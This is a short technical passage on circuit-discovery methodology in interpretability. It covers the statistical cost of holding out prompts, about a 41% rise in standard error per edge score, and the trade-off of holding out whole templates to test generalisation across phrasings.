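Holding out half the prompts from circuit discovery raises the standard error of each edge's score by about 41%. This matters little when a program can generate more prompts, but replacing the held-out prompts can be expensive when people have to write or check them. New prompts from the same templates can't show whether another phrasing uses different edges. Testing that requires holding out whole templates, which leaves fewer phrasings for finding the circuit.
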